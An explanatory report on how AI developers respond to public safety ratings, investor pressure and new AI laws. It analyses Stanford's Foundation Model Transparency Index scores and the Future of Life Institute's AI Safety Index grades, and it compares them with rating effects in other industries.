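# How AI developers respond to public safety ratings and investor pressure

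## How outside pressure reaches an AI developer, and how to tell whether it worked

AI developers are companies that train and release their own advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Laws that deal specifically with the safety of such models are recent. The European Union's rules began to apply in August 2025 and a few US states have followed. In December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as still legislating without a comprehensive federal law.

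People with no legal power over AI developers have still tried to influence them. Nonprofit groups publish safety ratings, which grade a developer's safety practices or its openness about them. Shareholders put requests to a vote at annual meetings, pension officials write letters, and customers set conditions or leave. It is hard to tell whether this pressure has caused developers to change anything, because they rarely state their reasons.

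Suppose a rater gives a company a low mark for not publishing a whistleblowing policy (the rules under which staff can report dangers without punishment), and the company publishes one some months later. The rater may well claim credit, but the company may have had the policy on its internal website for years, or may have published it because of a new law or a former employee's lawsuit. Raters do ask for such policies. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute advised the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to "establish and publicize a whistleblower policy".

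### Three routes that do not need a law

A low safety score hurts a developer only if people the company needs react to it. These people fall into roughly three groups.

Ratings work mostly through a company's reputation with staff, the press and politicians. Journalists report the grades, as Axios did in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), its article on the Institute's index. Employees read the coverage, and a company that depends on a small pool of researchers has reason to care what they think. Politicians can call executives to hearings. After the November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a tracker of lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies, including AI companies. Politicians can also write laws, so public embarrassment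 can lead to a legal duty, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate later.

Capital is the second route. If enough investors think a company is dangerous or badly run, they will want a higher return for funding it (the cost of capital), and some will not fund it at all. This affects a company only when it needs new money, so the pressure is greatest around a share sale. Anthropic registered for its first public offering in November 2026, and according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, almost a third of the filing concerned risks that its models could pose. Investors could take those risks into account in the price they offer, but showing that they did would take separate evidence. Shareholders can also vote on proposals, though the votes usually do not bind the company, and founders who hold shares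 with extra votes can outvote everyone else.

Customers affect a developer's revenue most directly, because they can stop paying. They may push for fewer limits as well as for more caution. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic lost the contract after refusing because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

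### Four kinds of response

A company that wants to satisfy a critic will usually start with the smallest concession, so it helps to sort responses by what the company gives up.

In a disclosure response, the developer publishes information it already had and changes nothing else. Answering a rater's questionnaire is one example. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), published in December on the Institute's behalf, announced that five leading companies had taken part in its survey and presented this as a first and a win for transparency. Companies can easily stop disclosing. xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not answer the next one.

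A policy response changes a written rule or commitment. For example, Google DeepMind extended its safety framework (the document that lists which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them) to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Changes can also weaken a policy, as several developers have done with their written pledges to pause.

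A practice response changes what the company does, such as starting to give outside testers access to each model before release. These changes are hard for outsiders to confirm because most of what they know about a company's practice comes from the company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

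Costly restraint means giving up revenue, time or a competitive position for the sake of safety, for example by delaying a release. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is an example, although nothing in the Institute's account suggests that a rating or an investor prompted it. The company must also have had a choice, so the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model does not count, because the US Commerce Department ordered it within days of the model's release in June 2026.

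Publishing the whistleblowing policy in the opening example counts as a policy response if the company wrote the policy after the low score, but only as disclosure if the policy already existed internally. The web page looks the same in both cases, so the date the company adopted the policy matters as much as the date it published it.

### What "in advance of financial loss" means

A change is anticipatory if the developer makes it before losing money over the problem through a lawsuit, lost contract, accident or fine. Plaintiffs have brought wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves. If a developer adds protections for distressed users after such a suit, the fear of damages explains the change, and the developer would probably have made it without any safety ratings. The change may be good, but it isn't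 evidence that outside critics can get a company to act before the harm, which is what people who publish ratings or write to boards hope to do.

A customer that threatens to leave unless the developer accepts an audit is applying pressure, and a developer that agrees at that point has acted in advance. If it agrees only after the customer has left, it has reacted to a loss. A company that tightens its rules after a competitor's accident has also acted in advance, since it has lost nothing itself, but the accident may explain the change better than anything a rater wrote.

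### The attribution test

Four questions help to decide whether the pressure caused the change:

1. Did the change follow the pressure?
2. Did it match the specific demand?
3. Did developers under no such pressure change too?
4. Does a law or an incident explain it better?

Timing is the easiest of these to check and the weakest as evidence. The Institute publishes its index about twice a year, so almost anything a graded company does will come within a few months of an edition. It is also hard to say when an edition starts to influence companies. For the 2026 summer edition, the Institute e-mailed its questionnaire on 20 April, sent the evidence to its reviewers on 3 June and published in July. Sixteen of the survey questions concerned whistleblowing policies. A company that adopted such a policy in May would have done so before it was graded but after reading the questions.

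A close match between a demand and a company's later change is stronger evidence of influence when the demand is unusual. The Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI did exactly that, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Many critics ask for measurable thresholds in safety frameworks, so a match there would be weaker evidence of the Institute's influence. A mismatch can still show that companies acted on the subject of a criticism without doing everything critics asked. The Institute found that five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks by mid-2026, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

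Comparing rated companies with unrated ones is the most useful test in principle but the hardest in practice. The index covers nine companies, chosen mainly because they build the most capable models, so the companies it leaves out tend to be smaller or less advanced. When there is no good comparison company, one can instead compare how a single company responds to different demands. If it adopts all the recommendations that a statute also requires and no others, it was probably responding to the statute.

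### The main rival explanation: new legal duties

As ratings and investor campaigns grew, four sets of rules appeared, all of which affect the documents that raters ask for.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties. According to the European Commission, the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models (models with a wide range of uses) applied from 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. Companies can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The Commission said in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that, for companies that sign, enforcement would focus on whether they follow the code.

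In the United States, California acted first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It takes effect in two stages (Illinois General Assembly).

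| Rules | Signed or adopted | Start date | What they require that raters also ask for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Code of Practice as a voluntary route) | 2024 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for existing ones | Transparency, and safety and security measures for the most advanced models |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protections |
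| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits | Published safety framework, incident reports, anonymous internal reporting for staff, yearly independent audit |

The three state laws use nearly the same template. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their differences help show what prompted a company's action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that only Illinois requires independent audits and that New York has no whistleblower provisions. A developer that hires an outside auditor in 2026 is therefore acting before any state requires it, although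 since September 2026 it might be honouring the White House accord, a voluntary pledge by six technology companies that includes external audits. Illinois requires companies to tell the relevant employees about their rights but not to post the reporting procedure publicly, so a company that posts it is doing more than that Act requires.

Companies respond to laws before they take effect. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached. The timing doesn't prove that the deadlines were the cause, but the observation is striking coming from a rater, because it offers an explanation other than the rater's own grades. In the test, a law therefore counts as a possible cause once companies can see it coming, which is no later than when a governor signs it.

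The findings in New York's RAISE Act are evidence in the other direction. Legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frameworks, and that the problem was uneven quality. If so, the law codified an existing practice and cannot explain why companies began it. However, the finding gives no dates, and the bill that contains it dates from 8 January 2026, a week after California's law took effect, so it is weak evidence of any particular company's motives.

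Some of the same people also influence both ratings and laws. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one sponsor of SB 53 was Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group. The group's founder, Sneha Revanur, sits on the panel that grades companies for the index. Anthropic supported the bill. The Institute gave its graders a summary of the state laws as a reference point for the 2026 edition. When a developer does something that both a rater and a law call for, the cause has to be judged from the dates and a comparison with other companies, because the action would fit either explanation.

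Meta declined to sign the European Code, citing "legal uncertainties", as ITPro reported, but the AI Act binds it anyway, so it is an imperfect comparison for the developers that signed. The American dates could still change, too. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

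### The opening example with dates

The companies and dates below are invented, except for the dates of SB 53. On 3 March 2025 a rater publishes a low score for Company A, a large Californian developer, citing its lack of a whistleblowing policy. Company A has had no accident, lawsuit or lost contract related to whistleblowing. It writes a policy and publishes it on 9 June 2025. Companies B and C, Californian developers of about the same size that the rater has never scored, publish theirs on 12 and 18 December 2025.

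Fourteen weeks after the score, Company A made the change the rater had asked for. B and C, which faced the same coming law but had no score, took six months longer. Newsom did not sign SB 53 until sixteen weeks after Company A's change. The rating is the best explanation, and the change counts as an anticipatory policy response. Some doubt remains because the bill was already before the legislature and Company A's lawyers could have been following it, though the lawyers at B and C could have been too.

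If Company A instead publishes on 15 December 2025 and everything else stays the same, the policy still follows the score and matches the demand, so the rater could issue the same press release. But Company A now publishes after one of its unscored competitors and before the other, eleven weeks after the governor signed the law and seventeen days before it takes effect. The law is then the better explanation, and the rating gets little or no credit.

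A date in late September 2025 would not settle the question, because the bill was already on the governor's desk and a careful company might have started drafting without waiting for him to sign.

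## Stanford's transparency scores, and what ratings did in other industries

Other industries had company ratings long before AI did, and researchers have studied how the rated companies reacted. Several of the studies had a good comparison group, which the AI cases mostly lack.

### Rated firms before AI

The corporate environmental rating is probably the closest precedent for a safety rating. In the early 1990s KLD Research & Analytics began rating US companies on their social and environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. KLD later rated more companies, and *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) treated that expansion as a natural experiment. The newly rated companies had not asked for a rating, so if the poorly rated ones then changed more than other firms did, the rating is a plausible cause. *Shamed and Able*, an earlier version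 of the study with data on more than 650 US firms, found that poor ratings spurred firms to improve their environmental performance. Poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply improved the most.

Good ratings may lead companies to behave less responsibly. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that firms rated favorably in KLD's first ratings performed worse afterwards. *BYU Marriott Study Shows When Good Corporate Ratings Are a Bad Thing* (BYU Marriott School, 2022), which appears to describe the same research, reports that in a sample of 379 firms, companies cut their charitable giving by about 25% right after KLD gave them high marks for philanthropy. The school attributes the cuts to the controversy over business philanthropy in the 1990s, which could make a high mark for it unwelcome. An AI developer that published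 a full list of its training data could be in a similar position, because the list would please transparency researchers but also draw scrutiny from copyright lawyers.

KLD's low marks were also more accurate than its high ones. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, checked the ratings against pollution and compliance records. Firms with more environmental "concerns" polluted slightly more in later years, while environmental "strengths" did not predict pollution. This is compatible with the finding that badly rated firms improved, because a heavy polluter can improve a lot and still pollute more than most firms.

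Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known success. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the cards raised inspection scores, made customers respond to differences in hygiene, and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the health gains, so some restaurants must have become cleaner. The share of restaurants with an A grade rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. More lenient inspections could explain the rise in grades, but not the fall in hospital admissions. The county also had advantages that a nonprofit lacks. Its officials carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003, and customers saw the grade when deciding where to eat.

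In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards showing how many patients died after bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite used national Medicare records to compare these two states with the rest of the country. They found that surgeons and hospitals had shifted towards healthier patients, who were less likely to die. The cards also helped to match patients with suitable hospitals, but on balance costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Leslie gave a similar warning in a 2005 article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, saying that health insurers might pursue the best grade even where the criteria were wrong.

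*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes a precedent from within AI. An audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three systems again and added two, from Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the first audit had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the two new systems had gaps about as large as those first found in the other three. All five companies had seen the same news and faced the same prospect of regulation, so being named is the most likely reason for the difference, although five companies is a small sample.

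If AI developers behave like these firms, the lowest scorers will probably improve most, and companies will probably start by publishing the information that is easiest to disclose. Part of any improvement will probably come from companies learning to satisfy the scorer, as the surgeons did.

### How the Stanford index works

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a wide range of data, that others can adapt for many purposes. A team based mainly at Stanford University published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to encourage developers to share more information about these models.

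The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a point for each one that its public disclosures satisfy. In the first two editions, 32 indicators covered the resources that go into a model, such as training data, data workers and computing power. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 35 covered how the developer distributes it and what happens when people use it. For example, a developer gets one point for disclosing the wages it pays to data workers.

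Stanford's transparency scores reward companies for disclosing information, regardless of what it shows. A company that published the results of a weak safety test could outscore one that ran a thorough test and kept the results private. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades, by contrast, rate safety practices. A higher transparency score is by itself evidence only that a company disclosed more.

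The team changed its method between editions. For the October 2023 edition, it searched the web for public documents from ten companies. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, agreeing 85.2% of the time, and the companies had two weeks to object. For the May 2024 edition, the team kept the same 100 indicators but asked 19 companies to submit their own reports, and 14 did. Over several weeks of emails and video calls, those companies could then gain points by publishing new information.

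The team rewrote most of the indicators for the December 2025 edition, which appears to be the most recent. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and seven submitted reports. The team compiled reports for six more companies, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
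| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that submitted a report | none asked | 14 | 7 |
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

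One passage in the 2025 paper gives Anthropic a score of 43 and Meta a score of 28. The table uses 46 and 31 because those scores fit the published mean and the changes since 2024 that the paper lists.

### Why the mean rose in 2024

The mean score rose by 21 points in about seven months. The change in the list of companies explains little of the rise, because the eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average. The indicators and the standard for earning a point were the same, but companies now supplied the information themselves.

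Bommasani and colleagues found that companies published previously undisclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, stated that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days and used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs released its first model card (a summary document describing a model) for a model that was already on the market. OpenAI's only new disclosure concerned its tool for detecting AI-written text, which it had withdrawn for inaccuracy.

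Without the new information, the 2024 mean would have been about 44, still 7 points above the 2023 figure. Part of that gap may reflect documents the researchers missed in their 2023 search. When the team checked its own searches against the AI agent's for the 2025 edition, the agent had found information that the team had missed on about 13 indicators per company. If the 2023 search was similarly incomplete, the first scores were somewhat too low and some of the later improvement was not real.

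The 14 points of new information are among the clearest effects of a rating in any of the AI cases. Companies disclosed the information in answer to Stanford's specific questions, and no law required them to tell Stanford how much electricity they had used. They also assigned a number of people to the reports, and Wan and colleagues write that some companies developed internal processes to prepare them. The index was not the only influence, however, as some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were.

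The request for a report also seems to have had more effect than the earlier low score. Companies first scored in 2024 averaged 57.5, and those also scored in 2023 averaged about 58. If the 2023 scores had led companies to disclose more, the repeat group should have been well ahead. The comparison is imperfect, because four of the six newcomers had released their flagship models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, and such companies tend to score higher. The repeat group also excludes Cohere and Inflection, which both scored below the mean in 2023 and declined to take part in 2024.

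### Why it fell in 2025

Because the indicators and the companies both changed, Wan and colleagues are only partly right to describe the fall from 58 to 41 as a reversal of the progress made in 2024.

Only nine of the 2025 indicators are unchanged. The team wrote 55 new ones and revised, split or merged old ones to make the other 36. Several became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

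About 11 points of the 17-point fall in the published mean between the 2024 and 2025 editions came from changes in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points on average, from 55.3 to 49.2. The five that appeared in 2024 but not in 2025 had averaged 62.6, and they included the top scorer, a joint project of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow with 85 points. The four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

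The 6-point average fall hides large differences between companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Mistral and Anthropic had submitted reports in 2024 but did not in 2025. Without them, the average barely changed, from 56.0 to 54.1, even though the criteria were harder. Not submitting a report didn't always lead to a large drop, though. Anthropic lost only 5 points and outscored every other large developer except IBM.

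The best group for judging whether ratings influence the most important developers is Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have scores in all three editions. Their average was 38.0 in 2023, 49.6 in 2024 and 38.4 in 2025. Most of the 2024 gain did not last, even allowing for the fact that the same score was harder to earn in 2025. That change means the companies were probably disclosing somewhat more in 2025 than in 2023, but nine unchanged indicators are too few to show how much more.

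Some companies clearly did withdraw information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Fewer companies now describe the stages of training and what each was meant to achieve. The index makes this kind of reversal easy because each edition scores a developer on its current flagship model. Meta's score was for Llama 2 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025. A company's disclosures about one model no longer count towards its score once a newer model replaces it, so the company has to decide to be open again each time.

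One company that did not take part said its team was too busy, another said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and a third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company serving businesses. The third reason is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of the risk of a model they build into their own products, and so have more reason to ask about it than ordinary users do.

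The process still drew out some information in 2025. After seeing their first scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points. The 18.9 figure includes corrections as well as new facts, so it can't be compared directly with the previous edition's 16.6 indicators.

### The predictions against the scores

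The lowest scorers improved most between 2023 and 2024, as the study of environmental ratings would suggest. Among companies scored in both years, the four with the lowest 2023 scores (Amazon, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and Google) gained about 25 points on average, twice as much as the four with the highest. OpenAI, which had scored 48, gained 1 point. The main exception was Hugging Face, which gained 32 points from a high starting score, though it entered a different model developed with different partners. But a company that scores 12 has much more room to improve than one that scores 54, and the pattern might have been weaker if Cohere and Inflection, which scored low in 2023, had been scored again in 2024.

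The pattern disappeared in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both editions, Amazon, Google and OpenAI had the lowest 2024 scores, and all three scored lower in 2025. IBM, which was already above average, gained the most. A low score can only shame a company into changing if the company cares what the rater's audience thinks. xAI, at the bottom, scored 14 after declining to submit a report in either 2024 or 2025.

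Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety research, and all five landed in the middle of the ranking. On the scores in the table above, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI came fourth to seventh of 13, and Meta came ninth, just behind DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but see little benefit in a high one. This would fit the older finding that poor ratings provoke more of a response than good ones, but the five companies are alike in many other ways that could also explain their similar scores.

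The prediction that companies improve first on the items that are easiest for them holds up better. In 2024, 12 of 14 developers described the risks of their models, but only 5 published tests for unintentional harm and 4 published tests for deliberate misuse. Average scores on rules for model behavior rose from 23% to 69%, which mostly required companies to state a policy and say how they enforced it. Scores on outside access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. The 2025 results look similar. Every company published terms of use and a log of changes to its model, and 12 of 13 published tests of what the model could do, but only 4 published risk tests when they released the model. Test results about a model's abilities help sell it, while results about its risks could be used against the company in court.

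Scores on computing power rose from 17% to 51% in 2024 even though the subject is commercially sensitive, but the gains were very uneven. AI21 Labs and the Hugging Face project each gained 86 percentage points, while the scores of Amazon, Google and OpenAI did not change. The same disclosure can harm one company more than another, and the companies with the largest models had the most to hide from competitors. This is close to Chatterji and Toffel's prediction that firms with lower costs of improvement would improve more.

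There is some evidence of gaming, though less than in heart surgery. The scoring rules in the first two editions were lenient, and the researchers gave points to companies that explicitly said they did not share certain information. Scores on data labor rose from 17% to 50%, in large part because more companies said that they used no outside data workers. The 11 developers that did not say this averaged 36%. The statement may well be true and is useful to know, but it takes a company no effort to make.

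The closest parallel to a surgeon choosing healthier patients is a developer choosing which model to have scored. In 2024 each company picked its own flagship. Microsoft entered Phi-2, a small model with openly available weights, and scored 62. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could raise its score by picking its most transparent model, and that they had no way to check which model mattered most. There is no evidence that Microsoft chose Phi-2 for that reason. In 2025 the companies chose in consultation with the index team. Model size may still affect scores. IBM, which has the highest score in the history of the index, reported a total cost of about $10 million for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model, and the developers thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about that computing power.

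### What stayed dark

Training data has been the most persistent gap in disclosure. In 2025 companies earned on average 15% of the points for disclosing properties of their data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. Only IBM disclosed where it licensed data from, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Companies have a strong financial reason to keep quiet, because copyright holders have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

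The public also knows little about how people use the models. In 2024 no company earned a point for disclosing the affected market sectors, the affected individuals, usage reports or statistics by country. In 2025 companies averaged 25% on usage data and 29% on impact. IBM and Writer accounted for much of that, partly because the new rules give points to a company that says it lacks the information and names who has it. Anthropic, which published an analysis of one million conversations with its model, did better on usage than the other large developers. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental effects of building their models. No company reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model's abilities, so outsiders can't judge whether good results reflect ability or memorization.

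Several indicators bear directly on safety. In 2025 seven companies disclosed risk thresholds, five named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. The clearest claim that the index influenced companies concerns security against theft of model weights. Most of the US companies had promised the Biden administration to protect their weights, but a separate study found that 11 of 16 companies that made such commitments had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies in their index now disclosed their measures, and they say the index led some of them to do so. The two studies cover different sets of companies, so the numbers don't measure the change precisely. Publishing existing security measures is a change in disclosure, and nobody claims that the index made the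 weights harder to steal.

New laws had little effect on the 2025 scores, because the seven companies prepared their reports in May and June, before the EU's rules began to apply and before California's governor signed SB 53. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11 points higher than the rest, but the final Code appeared partway through the process, and companies that are already more open may be more willing to sign. Wan and colleagues do see signs of the Code in what companies write. The Code names harmful manipulation as a risk, which explains Google DeepMind's decision to add manipulation to its safety framework at least as well as any rater's advice does.

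In future editions, the index's effect will be harder to separate from the law's. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, the subject on which three rounds of scoring had the least effect. If the next edition finds that companies have become more open about their data, the first thing to check will be whether they disclosed more than the EU's template requires.

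## The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices, which are closer to what the public wants to know than the disclosures that Stanford counts, but harder to measure. The Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. In a short summary of the latest edition, the Institute gives its aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". When the first edition appeared, the Institute quoted one of its graders, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who hoped that such evaluations would encourage companies to copy their more responsible competitors.

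### From evidence to a letter grade

The index divides safety into six domains. Risk assessment covers a company's tests for dangerous abilities. Current harms covers how its models behave on safety benchmarks and what damage they have done. Safety frameworks covers its written rules, governance covers its internal accountability, and information sharing covers its openness. Existential safety covers its plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Each domain has four to ten indicators, with a total of 37 in summer 2026. One indicator is whether the company runs human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it.

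Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence from company documents, benchmark results, press reports and a questionnaire for the companies. They arrange it in tables with a column for each company. In the table on biological and chemical risk that the Institute gave its graders in 2026, the entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists nine kinds of test and review, and the entry for Mistral's Large 3 is "Not Mentioned".

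A panel of outside reviewers then grades the companies. In 2026 it consisted of six academics and the founder of a youth advocacy group, all volunteers. Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain, and each reviewer decides how much the individual indicators should count. Not all of them grade every domain. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades into domain scores, then averages the six domain scores into an overall score, on a scale where A+ is 4.3 and F is 0. It keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

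The scoring can mislead a casual reader in two ways. Safety frameworks, with four indicators, count as much toward the overall score as information sharing, with ten. The Institute also appears to round scores down when it assigns letter grades. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in 2026 when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

### The grades since 2024

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies, and the fourth covers nine. The first two editions listed Z.ai as Zhipu AI.

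| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
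| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

No company has scored above a C+. The average score of the six companies rated in all four editions rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63 in 2026. Meta was the only company whose score rose that year. OpenAI gained the most across the four editions, almost a full point.

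Some of the changes in scores probably come from the graders. DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese AI regulation for the first time, so that they would not judge Chinese companies purely by Western habits of publishing. Both Chinese companies from the previous edition gained at least half a point. But the reviewers had the same kind of summary in 2026, and the scores of all three Chinese companies fell. DeepSeek's safety practices are unlikely to have improved that much in five months and then worsened again in seven, so a change of a few tenths of a point near the bottom of the table is weak evidence that a company's practices have changed.

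### Who answers the questionnaire

The first questionnaire had 85 questions. Later ones have had about 35, mostly on whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute lowered the transparency grade of any company that did not engage by one step, reducing its overall score by about 0.05. Since then, engagement with the survey has been one of the indicators.

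| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | answered | answered | answered | answered |
| OpenAI | declined | answered | answered | answered |
| Anthropic | sent public sources only | no | answered | answered |
| Google DeepMind | sent public sources only | no | answered | answered |
| Meta | sent public sources only | no | no | answered |
| xAI | answered | answered | answered | no |
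| DeepSeek | – | no | no | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | no | no |
| Mistral | – | – | – | no |

The Institute's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, treats these answers as evidence of influence. He told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and said of the number taking part, "It shows that they care". He named no company or employee. The number of respondents rose from two to five in the first year but has not risen since, even though the list of companies has grown. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported Tegmark's point that four of the five American companies were now answering, with Meta the only holdout. Four of the five also answered in 2026, but the holdout was xAI.

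xAI's silence matters because it had been one of the Institute's earliest supporters, and one of only two companies to answer the questions in 2024. The Institute gives no reason for the change. It may mean that xAI stopped caring about its grade, or only that nobody there had the time.

Answering the index's questionnaire predicts little about what a company does next. Of the six companies in all four editions, only Z.ai and xAI scored lower in 2026 than in 2024, and they were the two that answered the first questionnaire.

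Companies can draw criticism by being candid. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI is the only developer that has disclosed how its outside tests fit with its internal use of a model. It disclosed that testers finished only after a period of broad internal use, and one of the Institute's main recommendations to OpenAI is now to assess risks before such use. The other eight companies disclosed less and received no such recommendation.

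The Institute's summaries of the index's four editions cite no company document that gives the index as a reason for a change, which would be the most convincing evidence of influence. In Kulp's article, Tegmark's example of an improvement was Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy. The Institute had credited Google DeepMind with completing its survey and sharing details of that policy. The index probably caused this disclosure response, since the survey asked for the details.

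### Three recommendations from 2025

Each edition since July 2025 has come with advice for each company, so it is possible to check what happened next.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to do more risk assessment and to publish the results in the documentation for its next models. Meta did so. Its safety report for Muse Spark, the model the Institute graded in 2026, has more than 50 pages on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta reported that the model without safeguards reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

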